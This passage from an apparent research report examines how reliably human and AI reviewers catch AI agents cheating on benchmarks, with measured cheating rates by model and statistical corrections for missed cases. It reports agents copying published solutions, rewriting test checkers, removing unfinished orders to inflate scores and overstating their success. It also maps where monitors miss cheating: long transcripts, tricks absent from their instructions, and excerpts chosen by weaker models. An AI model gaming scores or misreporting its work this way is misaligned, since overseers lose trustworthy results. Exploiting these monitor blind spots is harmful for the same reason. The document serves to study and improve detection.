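Evidence of cheating is useful only if a reviewer notices it. The command that fetches a published solution may be one line among hundreds of messages, in a set of transcripts that otherwise contain no cheating. Several groups have measured how often AI reviewers notice cheating, mostly on easier material than a real evaluation produces. Far fewer have measured human reviewers directly, so estimates for them are based largely on arithmetic and on studies of similar jobs.

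### How long 1,000 transcripts take to read

Many transcripts in AISI's cybersecurity study exceeded 10,000 words. Adults silently read English prose at roughly 240 words a minute, so one person would need about 42 minutes to read 10,000 words and about 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, to read 1,000 such transcripts. That assumes the reader gets through code and error messages as quickly as prose and never stops to look anything up. At 90 minutes per transcript, the total is 1,500 hours, or about nine months. Even 90 minutes may be too little. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 auditors 90 minutes per research record, and the auditors did not tell sabotaged projects from honest ones significantly better than chance.

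The largest evaluations produce far more text than anyone could read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) puts some recent runs at 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. At three quarters of a word per token, 100 million tokens would take one person about two and a half working years to read. Much of that total is probably the same text counted again each time the model rereads it, but even a hundredth of it would take more than 50 hours.

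People can read smaller sets of transcripts. Five people graded about 1,500 for Mohl and colleagues. But when an evaluator reports that staff reviewed the transcripts of a large evaluation, the staff most likely read a selection, skimmed, or searched for keywords. Each of these lowers the detection rate, and evaluators seldom report by how much.

### Rare targets and tired readers

Someone reading for cheating spends most of the time looking at honest work. Psychologists have studied similar jobs for decades.

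Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, showed people cluttered pictures of objects and asked whether one of the objects was a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder when tools were rare, but people had learned that the answer was nearly always no, so they gave up sooner, often in less time than they usually needed to find a tool.

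Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that in many of these misses, people had seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "no". When the experimenters let them correct their last answer, they often did.

Tiredness is a separate problem. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. The pointer made 12 of these jumps every half hour. People missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. After that the miss rate rose only slightly.

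These percentages don't apply to reading transcripts. A transcript reader has minutes for each decision, can go back or search the text, and writes a verdict instead of pressing a key, so accidental responses should matter little. But cheating can be harder to recognize than a tool in a picture. Opening an old version of a file, for example, looks like ordinary work until the reader asks why the agent did it.

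The decision to stop looking probably does carry over. A reader whose last 200 transcripts were honest has reason to skim the next one. If readers do this, they miss a larger share of the cheating in sets where cheating is rare, so a detection rate measured on a set full of cheating overstates how much they would catch in a set with very little.

### Two readers and 39 transcripts

If careful readers often disagree about the same transcript, either at least one of them is making mistakes or they are using different standards. Two people labeled 39 passing transcripts for Luo and colleagues, judging whether each pass was legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34 of them (87%), but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.25.

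Kappa measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The same reader was harsher in every disagreement, so the published figures are enough to reconstruct both readers' answers:

| | Milder reader: unearned | Milder reader: legitimate |
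|---|---|---|
| Harsher reader: unearned | 33 | 5 |
| Harsher reader: legitimate | 0 | 1 |

The harsher reader called 38 of the 39 passes unearned, and the milder one called 33 unearned. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 32.3 transcripts on average. The readers agreed on 34, which is 1.7 more than chance. Agreement on all 39 would have been 6.7 more than chance, so the readers achieved 0.25 of the possible agreement beyond chance.

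Kappa is low mainly because nearly every transcript belonged in one category, so the two readers would have agreed on most of them by chance. Setting chance agreement at one half gives an adjusted kappa of 0.74. When the readers also had to say whether each unearned pass was a violation, they agreed less often (79%), but kappa rose to 0.54 because their labels were more spread out across the categories.

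The table is more useful than any of these coefficients for interpreting a clean review. Both readers identified the same 33 bad passes, which is reassuring. But of the six passes that at least one reader thought were legitimate, they agreed on only one. A sample with so few honest passes can't establish how well people agree on a mostly honest set, which is the kind that produces clean reviews.

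Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, because two readers may overlook the same thing. Mohl and colleagues found that their graders often had reasonable disagreements, and had them settle ambiguous cases together. The researchers still warn that the agreed grades may contain undetected misses. When planning their study, they had to assume a detection rate for human graders, and chose 80%.

### How AI reviewers do on labeled examples

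AI reviewers are cheap enough to read every transcript. In *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), each model cost less than $5 to run on about 5,000 examples from six public datasets. Roughly half of the examples involved cheating, and the model gave a probability from 0 to 100 that each one did.

The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen cheating example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best of the six models, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the examples, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off for flagging, and it doesn't show how much cheating a reviewer will catch at any particular cut-off.

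Most of the examples were short answers from models that researchers had prompted to cheat, which are much simpler than agent transcripts. Only 936 came from the two datasets of tool use over many steps, TRACE and MALT (METR's labeled collection of agent transcripts). The four strongest models that judged all six datasets had detection rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on these two than on the other four.

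The detection rates can be roughly calculated from the other published figures. At a cut-off of 50, Qwen 3.5 Flash caught about 94% of cheating in the simpler material and about 70% in the tool-use transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite caught about 94% and 66%. Both models' miss rates were five to six times as high on the tool-use transcripts, which most resemble a real evaluation.

Quan and colleagues caution that the two groups of datasets also differ in length, subject, labeling and the kinds of cheating they contain, so tool use may not be the cause. All four models correctly judged at least 98% of the examples in which an agent had rewritten the code that checks its work. They did worst on interference with the surrounding software, where their accuracy ranged from 54% to 72%, but there were at most 43 such examples.

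The results also leave out the hardest transcripts to review, those longer than 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words). The researchers excluded 153 such transcripts, all from MALT, which were more than a quarter of the MALT transcripts selected for the benchmark. Length probably matters a great deal. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites an experiment by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

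*RH-Detect* also tested whether an agent's written reasoning helps an AI reviewer, and the answer depended on the reviewer. Without the reasoning, the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950 on a set of 800 examples, while that of a much smaller Qwen model rose from 0.779 to 0.849 on a larger set. Perhaps the agents' explanations distracted the smaller model or persuaded it too easily. Both models did far worse with only the reasoning than with the whole example.

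### When the evidence is easy to see

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, judged AI reviewers much more favorably. They gave coding agents difficult programming-contest problems and left the test cases where the agents could read them, so an agent could write the expected answers into its program. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 as the reviewer raised one false alarm and had no known misses.

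The task was easier because the reviewer read the problem and the finished program, not the transcript, and a list of copied answers is easy to spot in a short program. The two cases GPT-5 missed both involved a problem with a faulty test. The reviewer did not have the tests, so an answer written to pass the faulty one could look like an honest mistake.

The test set also contained only 12 cases of cheating, about four of them on clearly specified problems, judging by the paper's breakdown by agent. Missing none of those four is compatible with a true miss rate of around 50%. People only spot-checked the programs that no method had flagged. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in larger projects, and cite METR's results on more complex tasks, where an AI reviewer missed 16.7% of cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts.

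The AI judges that Luo and colleagues used have a similar record on clear cases. They matched the two human readers on all 31 transcripts that both readers had put in the same category, out of three. Thirty of those 31 were unearned passes, so the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10% on cases clear enough for two people to agree. An evaluator can infer little from it about disputed cases.

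### The agent's report and the full log

An agent's final report is much quicker to read than its whole transcript, but it can be a poor guide to cheating. Kezendirane built a task in which an agent matches customer orders with delivery records. The agent sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score dishonestly, for example by removing unfinished orders from the list. It can also get an undeserved score through an honest mistake, by recording wrong quantities.

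In three scripted attempts at the same orders, every agent scored 100% after doing half the work properly. One agent had dropped the other orders from its list, and its report was literally true. The honest agent overstated its accuracy because it didn't know about its mistakes, so a reviewer who saw only these reports would have more reason to suspect the honest agent.

Reviewers may also give an agent's report too much weight even when they have other evidence. Kezendirane cites work by Advani in which no AI judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at spotting agents' false claims of success on one benchmark. The judges relied on signs such as a confident closing statement instead of checking what the agent had changed.

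With the complete log of actions and results, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 11 of 14 attempts to manipulate the score and wrongly flagged 3 of 35 honest failures. When Kezendirane added a summary of what each action had changed, such as which required orders the agent had removed, the model caught only 9 of the 14. With differently worded instructions, adding the summary reduced the number caught from 10 to 6. The samples are small, but these results don't support the idea that more evidence always helps.

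Changing the instructions did even less for a weaker reviewer. Given the same summaries, Llama 3.1 8B caught 4 of the 14 attempts under one version of the instructions and flagged none of the 35 honest failures. Under another version, it caught 13 attempts but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. The new wording mostly made the model more likely to flag anything. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14 with one false alarm, but Kezendirane wrote those rules for the two kinds of manipulation that counted.

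### What reviewers need to know

Extra information helps when the transcript lacks it, as with the intended solutions CAISI gave its AI reviewers. These were the developers' own fixes for coding tasks, and solution scripts or write-ups for security puzzles. Kezendirane's summaries, by contrast, restated what the reviewer could already work out from the log.

CAISI also found that AI reviewers did best with concrete examples of behavior to flag and behavior to ignore, and it built a separate list for each benchmark. To write these lists, it ran an early version of the reviewers, had people check what the reviewers flagged, and revised the instructions. The reviewers returned the numbers of the messages where the suspicious behavior occurred, so people could go straight to those messages. CAISI kept the human verdicts to test later versions of the reviewers.

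The early reviewers were meant to flag too much, because people can dismiss a false alarm but can't recover a case they never see. This can still greatly reduce how much people have to read. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating and a reviewer flags nine of them along with 200 honest ones. People then have 209 transcripts to read, which takes about 310 hours at 90 minutes each, instead of 1,500 hours for the full set. Cheating also appears in about one in 23 of the transcripts they read instead of one in 100, which should help if rarity makes readers careless.

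But the tenth case stays hidden unless someone also reads transcripts that the first pass did not flag. People may also agree too readily with an AI reviewer whose explanation they have just read. Mohl and colleagues let their graders see the AI reviewers' output during the final test, so the grades used to assess those reviewers were not fully independent of them.

Automatic searches can point a reviewer to likely evidence of cheating while leaving the verdict to the reviewer. Luo and colleagues first scan every passing transcript for signs such as commands that read version history, contact with outside servers, and use of files that the grader depends on. If an agent has read the version history, the scan compares the command's output with the agent's submission. An AI judge then reads every transcript, whether or not the scan found anything, and a second judge challenges the verdict.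 A third step settles any disagreement between the judges. These later steps changed 7.9% of verdicts.

Using a cheap model to select what a stronger one reads is riskier than letting the stronger one choose for itself. When Qwen 3.5 Flash chose its own excerpts from each example in *RH-Detect* and judged only those, its AUROC was 0.958. When GPT-5 Nano, a weaker model, chose the excerpts for Flash to judge, the AUROC fell to 0.879. Flash couldn't flag evidence that Nano had left out.

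### One reviewer or several

Using several AI reviewers helps most when they miss different things. Mohl and colleagues tested two on runs of existing benchmarks, without planting any faults in the test transcripts. One of the problems they looked for was access to the answer, where a transcript shows that the model could get information that let it pass without doing the intended work. This is broader than cheating, since the task itself sometimes gave the answer away. People checked 333 of 1,081 transcripts, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full set:

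| Rule for flagging a transcript | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 flags it | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 flags it | 42% | 5% |
| Either model flags it | 75% | 20% |
| The average of their ratings, rounded down, is high enough | 39% | 4% |

If the two models missed cases independently, about 17% of cases would get past both (30% of 58%). The estimate was 25%, so adding the second reviewer helped less than the separate rates would suggest. The margin of error is wide enough to include 17%, but the models probably do miss the same cases more often than chance would predict, because they followed the same instructions and read the same transcripts, and a case that is obscure to one is likely to be obscure to the other.

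The rule for combining reviewers matters at least as much as their number. Averaging the two models' ratings produced fewer false alarms than either model alone, but also the lowest detection rate in the table. CAISI combines the scores of several reviewers and found that this evened out the occasional errors of a single model. But an average can hide a strong minority view. If three reviewers rate a transcript 9, 3 and 2 out of 10, the mean is 4.7. An evaluator who counts only transcripts with a mean of at least 5 would leave it out, even though one reviewer was nearly certain it showed cheating. That cut-off is sensible for an evaluator who wants to publish only solid cases. To support a claim that nobody cheated, it would be better to have a person check every transcript that any reviewer rates highly.

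CAISI also looked for borderline transcripts on which its reviewers disagreed, and used them to find and rewrite unclear rules. Some of the disagreements in Mohl's study had a similar cause. On a benchmark made of conversations with simulated customers, GPT-5.4 mistook the normal back-and-forth for leaked information, while Sonnet 4.6 did not. On another benchmark, where setting up the software is part of the task, GPT-5.4 often treated the missing software as a fault.

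Mohl and colleagues did little to optimize their reviewers and describe the results as a reasonable lower bound. Stronger models released since then would probably catch more. But detection rates varied between benchmarks, so a rate measured on one may not hold on another.

### Evidence spread over many transcripts

Reviewers usually read one transcript at a time, which doesn't work when no single transcript contains enough evidence. Stein and colleagues designed their auditing method, Meerkat, for such cases. It works in four steps:

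1. It converts each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar transcripts have similar numbers.
2. It sorts the transcripts into clusters, and the clusters into larger clusters.
3. An AI agent receives the clusters, the transcripts and a plain-language description of the violation. It passes quickly over clusters that look harmless and compares the transcripts in the suspicious ones.
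4. The agent returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, a score for each transcript, and any groups of transcripts that show a violation when read together.

The researchers tested Meerkat on sets in which a user had split one harmful project into six innocent-looking requests, mixed in with up to about 600 ordinary ones. On the biology projects, a reviewer that read each transcript separately found almost nothing in the largest sets. Meerkat, using the same model, did clearly better but still poorly. Its average precision was 0.14, where 1 means that all the relevant transcripts rank above all the others.

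The clusters seem to account for much of the method's success even for cheating, where its advantage was smaller. An AI agent given the same transcripts without the clusters often failed, especially when there were more transcripts.

The results also varied between identical runs. On one hard case of split-up misuse, GPT-5.4 did better than chance in one run out of ten at its lowest reasoning setting and in five out of ten at its highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. Most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed. An evaluator who ran such an audit once and found nothing would learn little, even at the highest setting. Several independent runs would be more convincing if the evaluator reported all of them.

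### Cheating that no one has described to the reviewer

A reviewer may see an action, describe it correctly and still not flag it. Kezendirane tested this with a third way to raise the score on the order-matching task. The agent added orders nobody had asked it to handle and completed them, which raised the completed share of its list. None of the instructions to the reviewers mentioned this trick.

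Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of 25 such attempts, so its true detection rate for this trick is probably below 13%. Yet 82 of its 100 explanations, across four combinations of instructions and evidence, mentioned the extra orders. It still flagged none when the instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. It had caught every scripted example of the two kinds of manipulation that the instructions did mention.

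Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker reviewer, flagged all 25 cheating attempts from the full log and none of the 25 honest ones. But its explanations described the agent removing required orders, which had not happened. A person who checked those explanations against the log might well have dismissed all 25 correct alarms.

Training a reviewer on known cheating doesn't reliably solve this problem. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of their six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Training improved the model's results on five of the datasets, but on the sixth its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729. In a separate test, a high score on one answer format didn't carry over to another. A model trained on written answers scored 0.997 on other written answers but 0.445 on multiple-choice ones, slightly worse than guessing.

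Expert investigators have similar trouble with their AI tools. In the July 2026 incident, the investigators' first search for deception found none of the falsified records. Wijk and colleagues also used an AI classifier to sort the agents' messages by purpose, and found it "especially unreliable" at distinguishing two kinds of attempt to get past the scorer. They merged the two categories, which is a reasonable fix when the classifier has at least flagged the message as a problem. Merging doesn't help when the classifier labels such a message harmless, and these are the errors that can lead a review to wrongly conclude that no cheating occurred.

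## How common cheating is, and what that does to a clean result

If a reviewer misses one in five cases of cheating, the chance that a cleared transcript involves cheating depends heavily on how common cheating was in the transcripts reviewed.

### One cleared transcript

If agents cheated in 5% of 1,000 transcripts, 50 transcripts would involve cheating and 950 would be honest. A reviewer who flags 80% of cheating transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones would flag 40 of the cheating transcripts and clear 10. The same reviewer would flag 19 of the honest transcripts and clear 931. Of the 941 cleared transcripts, 10, or about 1%, would involve cheating.

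Suppose the same reviewer reads 1,000 transcripts with a cheating base rate of 68%, the rate Luo and colleagues found among tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer flags 544 of the 680 cheating transcripts and clears the other 136, along with about 314 of the 320 honest ones. This time 136 of the 450 cleared transcripts, or 30%, involve cheating.

Bayes' rule does the same calculation for any base rate b, detection rate d and false alarm rate f:

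chance of cheating in a cleared transcript = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

- With b = 5%, this is 0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.010 / 0.941 = 1.1%.
- With b = 68%, it is 0.68 × 0.20 / (0.68 × 0.20 + 0.32 × 0.98) = 0.136 / 0.450 = 30%.

The review's effect is easier to see in odds, the chance of cheating divided by the chance of honesty. Clearing a transcript multiplies the odds of cheating by (1 − d) / (1 − f), which is about 0.2 here whatever the base rate. Odds of 1 to 19 become about 1 to 93, and odds of roughly 2 to 1 become roughly 3 to 7.

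Raising the detection rate to 95% cuts the 30% to 10%. The false alarm rate hardly matters for a cleared transcript, since raising it from 2% to 20% only moves the 30% to 35%.

Nobody would call the second set clean, because the reviewer flagged about 550 transcripts. Suppose all 1,000 were passes and the evaluator counted the flagged ones as failures. The corrected score would seem free of cheating, but 30% of the remaining passes would still be undeserved.

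### Measured rates

Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing transcripts from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. They compared each developer's models on tasks the models had passed, and counted a task if any passing attempt at it contained a confirmed violation. Some of the results, including those for Anthropic's Fable models, were:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | MCP Atlas (tool use) |
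|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% (12 of 49) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 4% (3 of 67) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% (36 of 49) | 1% (1 of 67) | 0% (0 of 295) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% (4 of 36) | 3% (2 of 67) | 0.3% (1 of 295) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2% (2 of 104) | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% (71 of 104) | 13% (10 of 78) | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% (0 of 96) | 0% (0 of 68) | 0% (0 of 184) |

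On SWE-bench Pro, both developers' violation rates rose steeply and then fell sharply. Little of the drop comes from models failing tasks whose answers they used to copy, which removes those tasks from the count. Of the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 (67%). The earlier rise may be understated, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one.

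Differences in what the agents could access are harder to rule out as an explanation for the decline. Most of the decline was in copying from version histories, which fell from 84 violations for GPT-5.6 Sol to one for GPT-6 Astra across the benchmarks. Because the models' access to those histories differed, Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with a shortcut they were free to ignore. Each agent got a table of data and had to improve its predictions on a public test set. In one task, the same entities, such as users, appeared in both the training and the test data, so an agent could look up a user's typical value instead of predicting it. That raises the public score but fails on new users, whose data the researchers had kept back. AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude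 Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low in large part because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the others, its rate was 46.8%.

Rates seem to be much lower in everyday programming. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which makes tools for analyzing agents' behavior. AI judges looked for agents that oversold their success or weakened monitoring and review without permission. They found severe cases of each in about 2% of sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% or fewer of Transluce's own sessions. These behaviors are related to cheating but not the same, since most users don't run a scorer, and the figures leave out milder cases.

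Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives some of the most recent figures. As of December 2026, it covers 20 models on 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which the same developer released within a week of Neon, in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Gray Swan's count includes deleting another team's file to free up space, which many other studies would not call cheating.

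Earlier work also found large differences in cheating rates between sets of tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a rate of 0.7% for OpenAI's o3 on HCAST, a suite of general tasks, and 30.4% on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every attempt.

### Why the rates differ so much

METR suggested three reasons why o3's rate was higher on RE-Bench. The model could see the whole scoring function there, which made it easier to exploit and may also have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they ran on different agent software. METR had not determined which of these explained the difference.

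Agents seem to cheat more often when the answers are within reach. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the solution and tests to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and used monitoring software to log every time an agent opened one of these files. With the original instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one in 34.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 30.7%. In runs of the ordinary benchmark with the same agent software, Luo and colleagues had confirmed violations by these models on 13% and 4% of the passed tasks they compared.

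Easier access probably accounts for much of this gap, but the two groups also counted different things. Roth and colleagues counted any opening of the files, whatever the agent did next. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. Evaluators would disagree about whether that was cheating or a failure to secure the task's files.

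Instructions can change the rate of cheating severalfold. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks and gave the agents web search tools. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. Asking the agents to solve the task legitimately lowered this to 14.7%, and listing banned actions with a threat of automatic failure lowered it to 5.9%. But on BaitBench, a rule against invalid shortcuts lowered the average rate by only six percentage points. In Roth's experiment, a vague warning about vulnerabilities roughly halved the rate for most models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%.

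Models tend to cheat more on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that took models longer to solve, and Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that models with cheating rates near zero on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. ImpossibleBench is an extreme case, because its tests contradict the specification and nobody can complete its tasks honestly. Four of the models Roth and colleagues tested cheated on 78% to 100% of those tasks, but on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. The ranking of the four also changed with the test. GLM-5.2 cheated most often when Roth and colleagues planted the answers, and least often on ImpossibleBench.

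Impossible tasks don't always produce high cheating rates. In one BaitBench task, agents had to predict coin flips from random noise. Its rate was 16.3%, the lowest of the three tasks, compared with 82.5% for the task with repeated users. Agents often read the test answers in the coin-flip task, but the judges had instructions not to count this as cheating unless it carried through to the submitted solution.

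The measured rate of cheating can depend as much on the definition as on the behavior. Among GPT-5.1 Codex's 104 passes on SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed two violations. They classified another 29 passes as unearned but didn't have enough evidence that the exploitation was deliberate. The rate is 2% without those 29 and 30% with them. BaitBench uses a broad definition. Its judges could count a submission with clean code as reward hacking if ordinary optimization had produced a score that didn't carry over to new data.

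The three audits of Cybench report different rates of cheating for several of these reasons at once. The rates are the 37.1% above, CAISI's 0.3% of logs, and the 3.4% of passes reported by Stein and colleagues. Kouremetis and colleagues also found that all but one of their 22 models cheated when nothing in the instructions discouraged it. They count a pass as cheated if the transcript contains any attempt to cheat, such as a search for the competition's name together with "writeup", even if the agent then solved the puzzle itself. Stein and colleagues put 11 such passes in a separate category. Counting those as cheated raises their rate only to 5.8% (27 of 464), so most of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models, the instructions, how easily agents could access the web, and how widely the auditors searched for suspicious behavior.

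### Borrowed base rates

The differences above make it risky for an evaluator who has no cheating rate for a new model or benchmark to borrow one from another. Someone who had seen Fable 5 cheat on 1.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks might assume the same rate for SWE-bench Pro. With the reviewer from the earlier example, they would expect cheating in 0.3% of the transcripts that passed review. At the rate Luo and colleagues found, the figure is 36%. The borrowed rate is too low by a factor of about 50, which makes the estimate for passed transcripts too low by a factor of more than 100.

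The previous model's cheating rate can be a poor estimate for the next model, either too low or too high. Fable 5 cheated three times as often as Opus 4.7, and Fable 5.1 cheated less than a sixth as often as Fable 5. Even a correct average for a benchmark can mislead about a single task. o3 always cheated on one RE-Bench task, so any transcript from that task that a reviewer cleared would have been a missed case of cheating.

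A range of base rates is more honest than a single figure. If an evaluator can say only that the base rate is between 1% and 50%, the chance of cheating in each transcript the same reviewer clears is between 0.2% and 17%. If that range is too wide to be useful, the evaluator needs to estimate the base rate from their own transcripts.

### Rates that depend on reviewers

People usually estimate the cheating rate in their own transcripts by counting what reviewers flag, and most published rates also come from reviewers. Using these rates to interpret a clean review is circular. If reviewers miss a kind of cheating, the measured base rate is too low, which makes the next clean review look more convincing than it is.

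While designing their audit, Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge did well on short transcripts but overlooked cheating in those with more than 100 messages. Their average transcript had about 111. They added a search for suspicious commands and queries, sent disagreements back to the judge, and had a person settle the rest. These steps must have recovered some cases, but the search finds only patterns that someone thought to include.

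Some measurements of cheating don't depend entirely on reading transcripts. Roth's file logs work whether or not anybody reads a transcript. BaitBench's hidden data gives a second signal, and the runs that the judges classified as reward hacking did much worse on it than the others. But the judges had seen those results, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files with each other and with human review. They found that held-out tests added very little to what the AI judge caught in unambiguous cases. So rates based on review are probably about right for blatant cheating in short programs.

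Independent evidence of cheating is easiest to get where researchers have planted the opportunity. Roth's figures reliably show how often agents open a folder of answers that someone has left for them to find, but they don't cover other kinds of cheating or how often agents find an opportunity to cheat on an ordinary benchmark. Evaluators mostly still have to rely on reading transcripts to estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary benchmarks.

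### Correcting for misses and false alarms

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published what is now the standard correction. It starts from the fact that the flagged transcripts are a mixture of detected cheating and false alarms. If a is the share of transcripts flagged, then:

a = b × d + (1 − b) × f

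Solving for the base rate gives:

b = (a − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the reviewer with the 80% detection rate and 2% false alarm rate flags 332 of 1,000 transcripts. The corrected base rate is (0.332 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.312 / 0.78 = 40%. As a check, 400 cheating transcripts would produce 320 correct flags and 600 honest ones would produce 12 false alarms, for a total of 332. If the two error rates are exactly right, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way.

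The correction can also lower the estimate. If the reviewer flags only 25 transcripts, the corrected rate is 0.005 / 0.78, or 0.6%, because most of the flags are probably false alarms. With these error rates, the raw count is too high when the true rate is below about 9% and too low when it is above. A count of flagged transcripts, which people often call a lower bound, can safely be treated as one only after somebody has checked the flags.

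If reviewers check every flag and dismiss all the false alarms, f is zero and the formula becomes a / d. Eight confirmed cases at a detection rate of 80% would suggest ten in total. The detection rate must then cover both flagging and review, so real cases that reviewers wrongly dismiss count as missed.

### When the correction breaks down

The correction fails when the reviewer flags nothing, which is the result that matters most here. The formula then gives −0.02 / 0.78, a base rate of −2.6%. A negative rate means that the error rates don't fit the transcripts. A reviewer with a 2% false alarm rate should wrongly flag about 20 of 1,000 honest transcripts, so zero flags would be extremely unlikely. Either the false alarm rate is lower on this material or someone has already removed the false alarms. Setting the false alarm rate to zero doesn't help much, because the estimate is then zero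 whatever the detection rate. Luo's 0 of 96 would stay at zero even if the judges missed nine cases in ten. An evaluator with no detections needs an upper limit on the base rate instead of a corrected estimate.

When judges flag only a few sessions, false alarms can make up a large share of the flags. Zhang's judges flagged severe weakening of oversight in 1.9% of the public sessions. If they caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, the corrected rate would be 1.1%. But the rate in Transluce's own 3,671 sessions rounds to 0.0%, so the judges flagged at most one of them. Their false alarm rate on those sessions must have been far below 1%, so most of the public cases are probably real, unless the public sessions were much harder to judge.

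The correction also magnifies sampling error in the flagged share when the reviewer is weak, because it divides by d − f. For a reviewer with a detection rate of 39% and a false alarm rate of 4%, like one of the combinations that Mohl and colleagues tested, it multiplies that error by almost three. If the two rates are equal, the flags contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

The biggest problem is usually that the detection rate was measured on material other than the transcripts under review. Qwen 3.5 Flash caught about 94% of cheating in simple examples and 70% in tool-use transcripts. With 332 flags and a false alarm rate of 2%, a 94% detection rate implies that agents cheated in 34% of attempts, while a 70% rate implies 46%. Cheating that leaves no trace can distort the estimate more. If half of all cheating is invisible in the transcript and the reviewer catches 80%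 of the rest, the overall detection rate is only about 40%, and the same 332 flags imply that agents cheated in about 80% of attempts.

So the correction doesn't remove the circularity, because a detection rate measured on cases that reviewers have already found is too high. The rate has to come from cases identified in another way. Roth and colleagues have published their transcripts, and their file logs record 359 runs in which an agent opened the planted files. An evaluator could give those transcripts to a reviewer without the logs and count how many of the 359 the reviewer flags. This would measure detection of only one rather conspicuous kind of cheating, and each other kind would need its own test.

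## How many transcripts must be read, and by how reliable a reviewer

When reviewers find no cheating, an evaluator can't estimate the base rate by correcting the count, but can work out how high the rate might be. In 1983 James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave doctors a shortcut for the same problem, called the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a complication, the upper 95% confidence limit on the complication rate is about 3/n.

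### The rule of three

Suppose agents cheat in a share r of attempts, and a reviewer who misses nothing reads n transcripts chosen at random. Each transcript has a 1 − r chance of being honest, so the chance that all n are honest is (1 − r)^n. The upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. For 300 clean transcripts, the limit is 1%. The approximation is also close in small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

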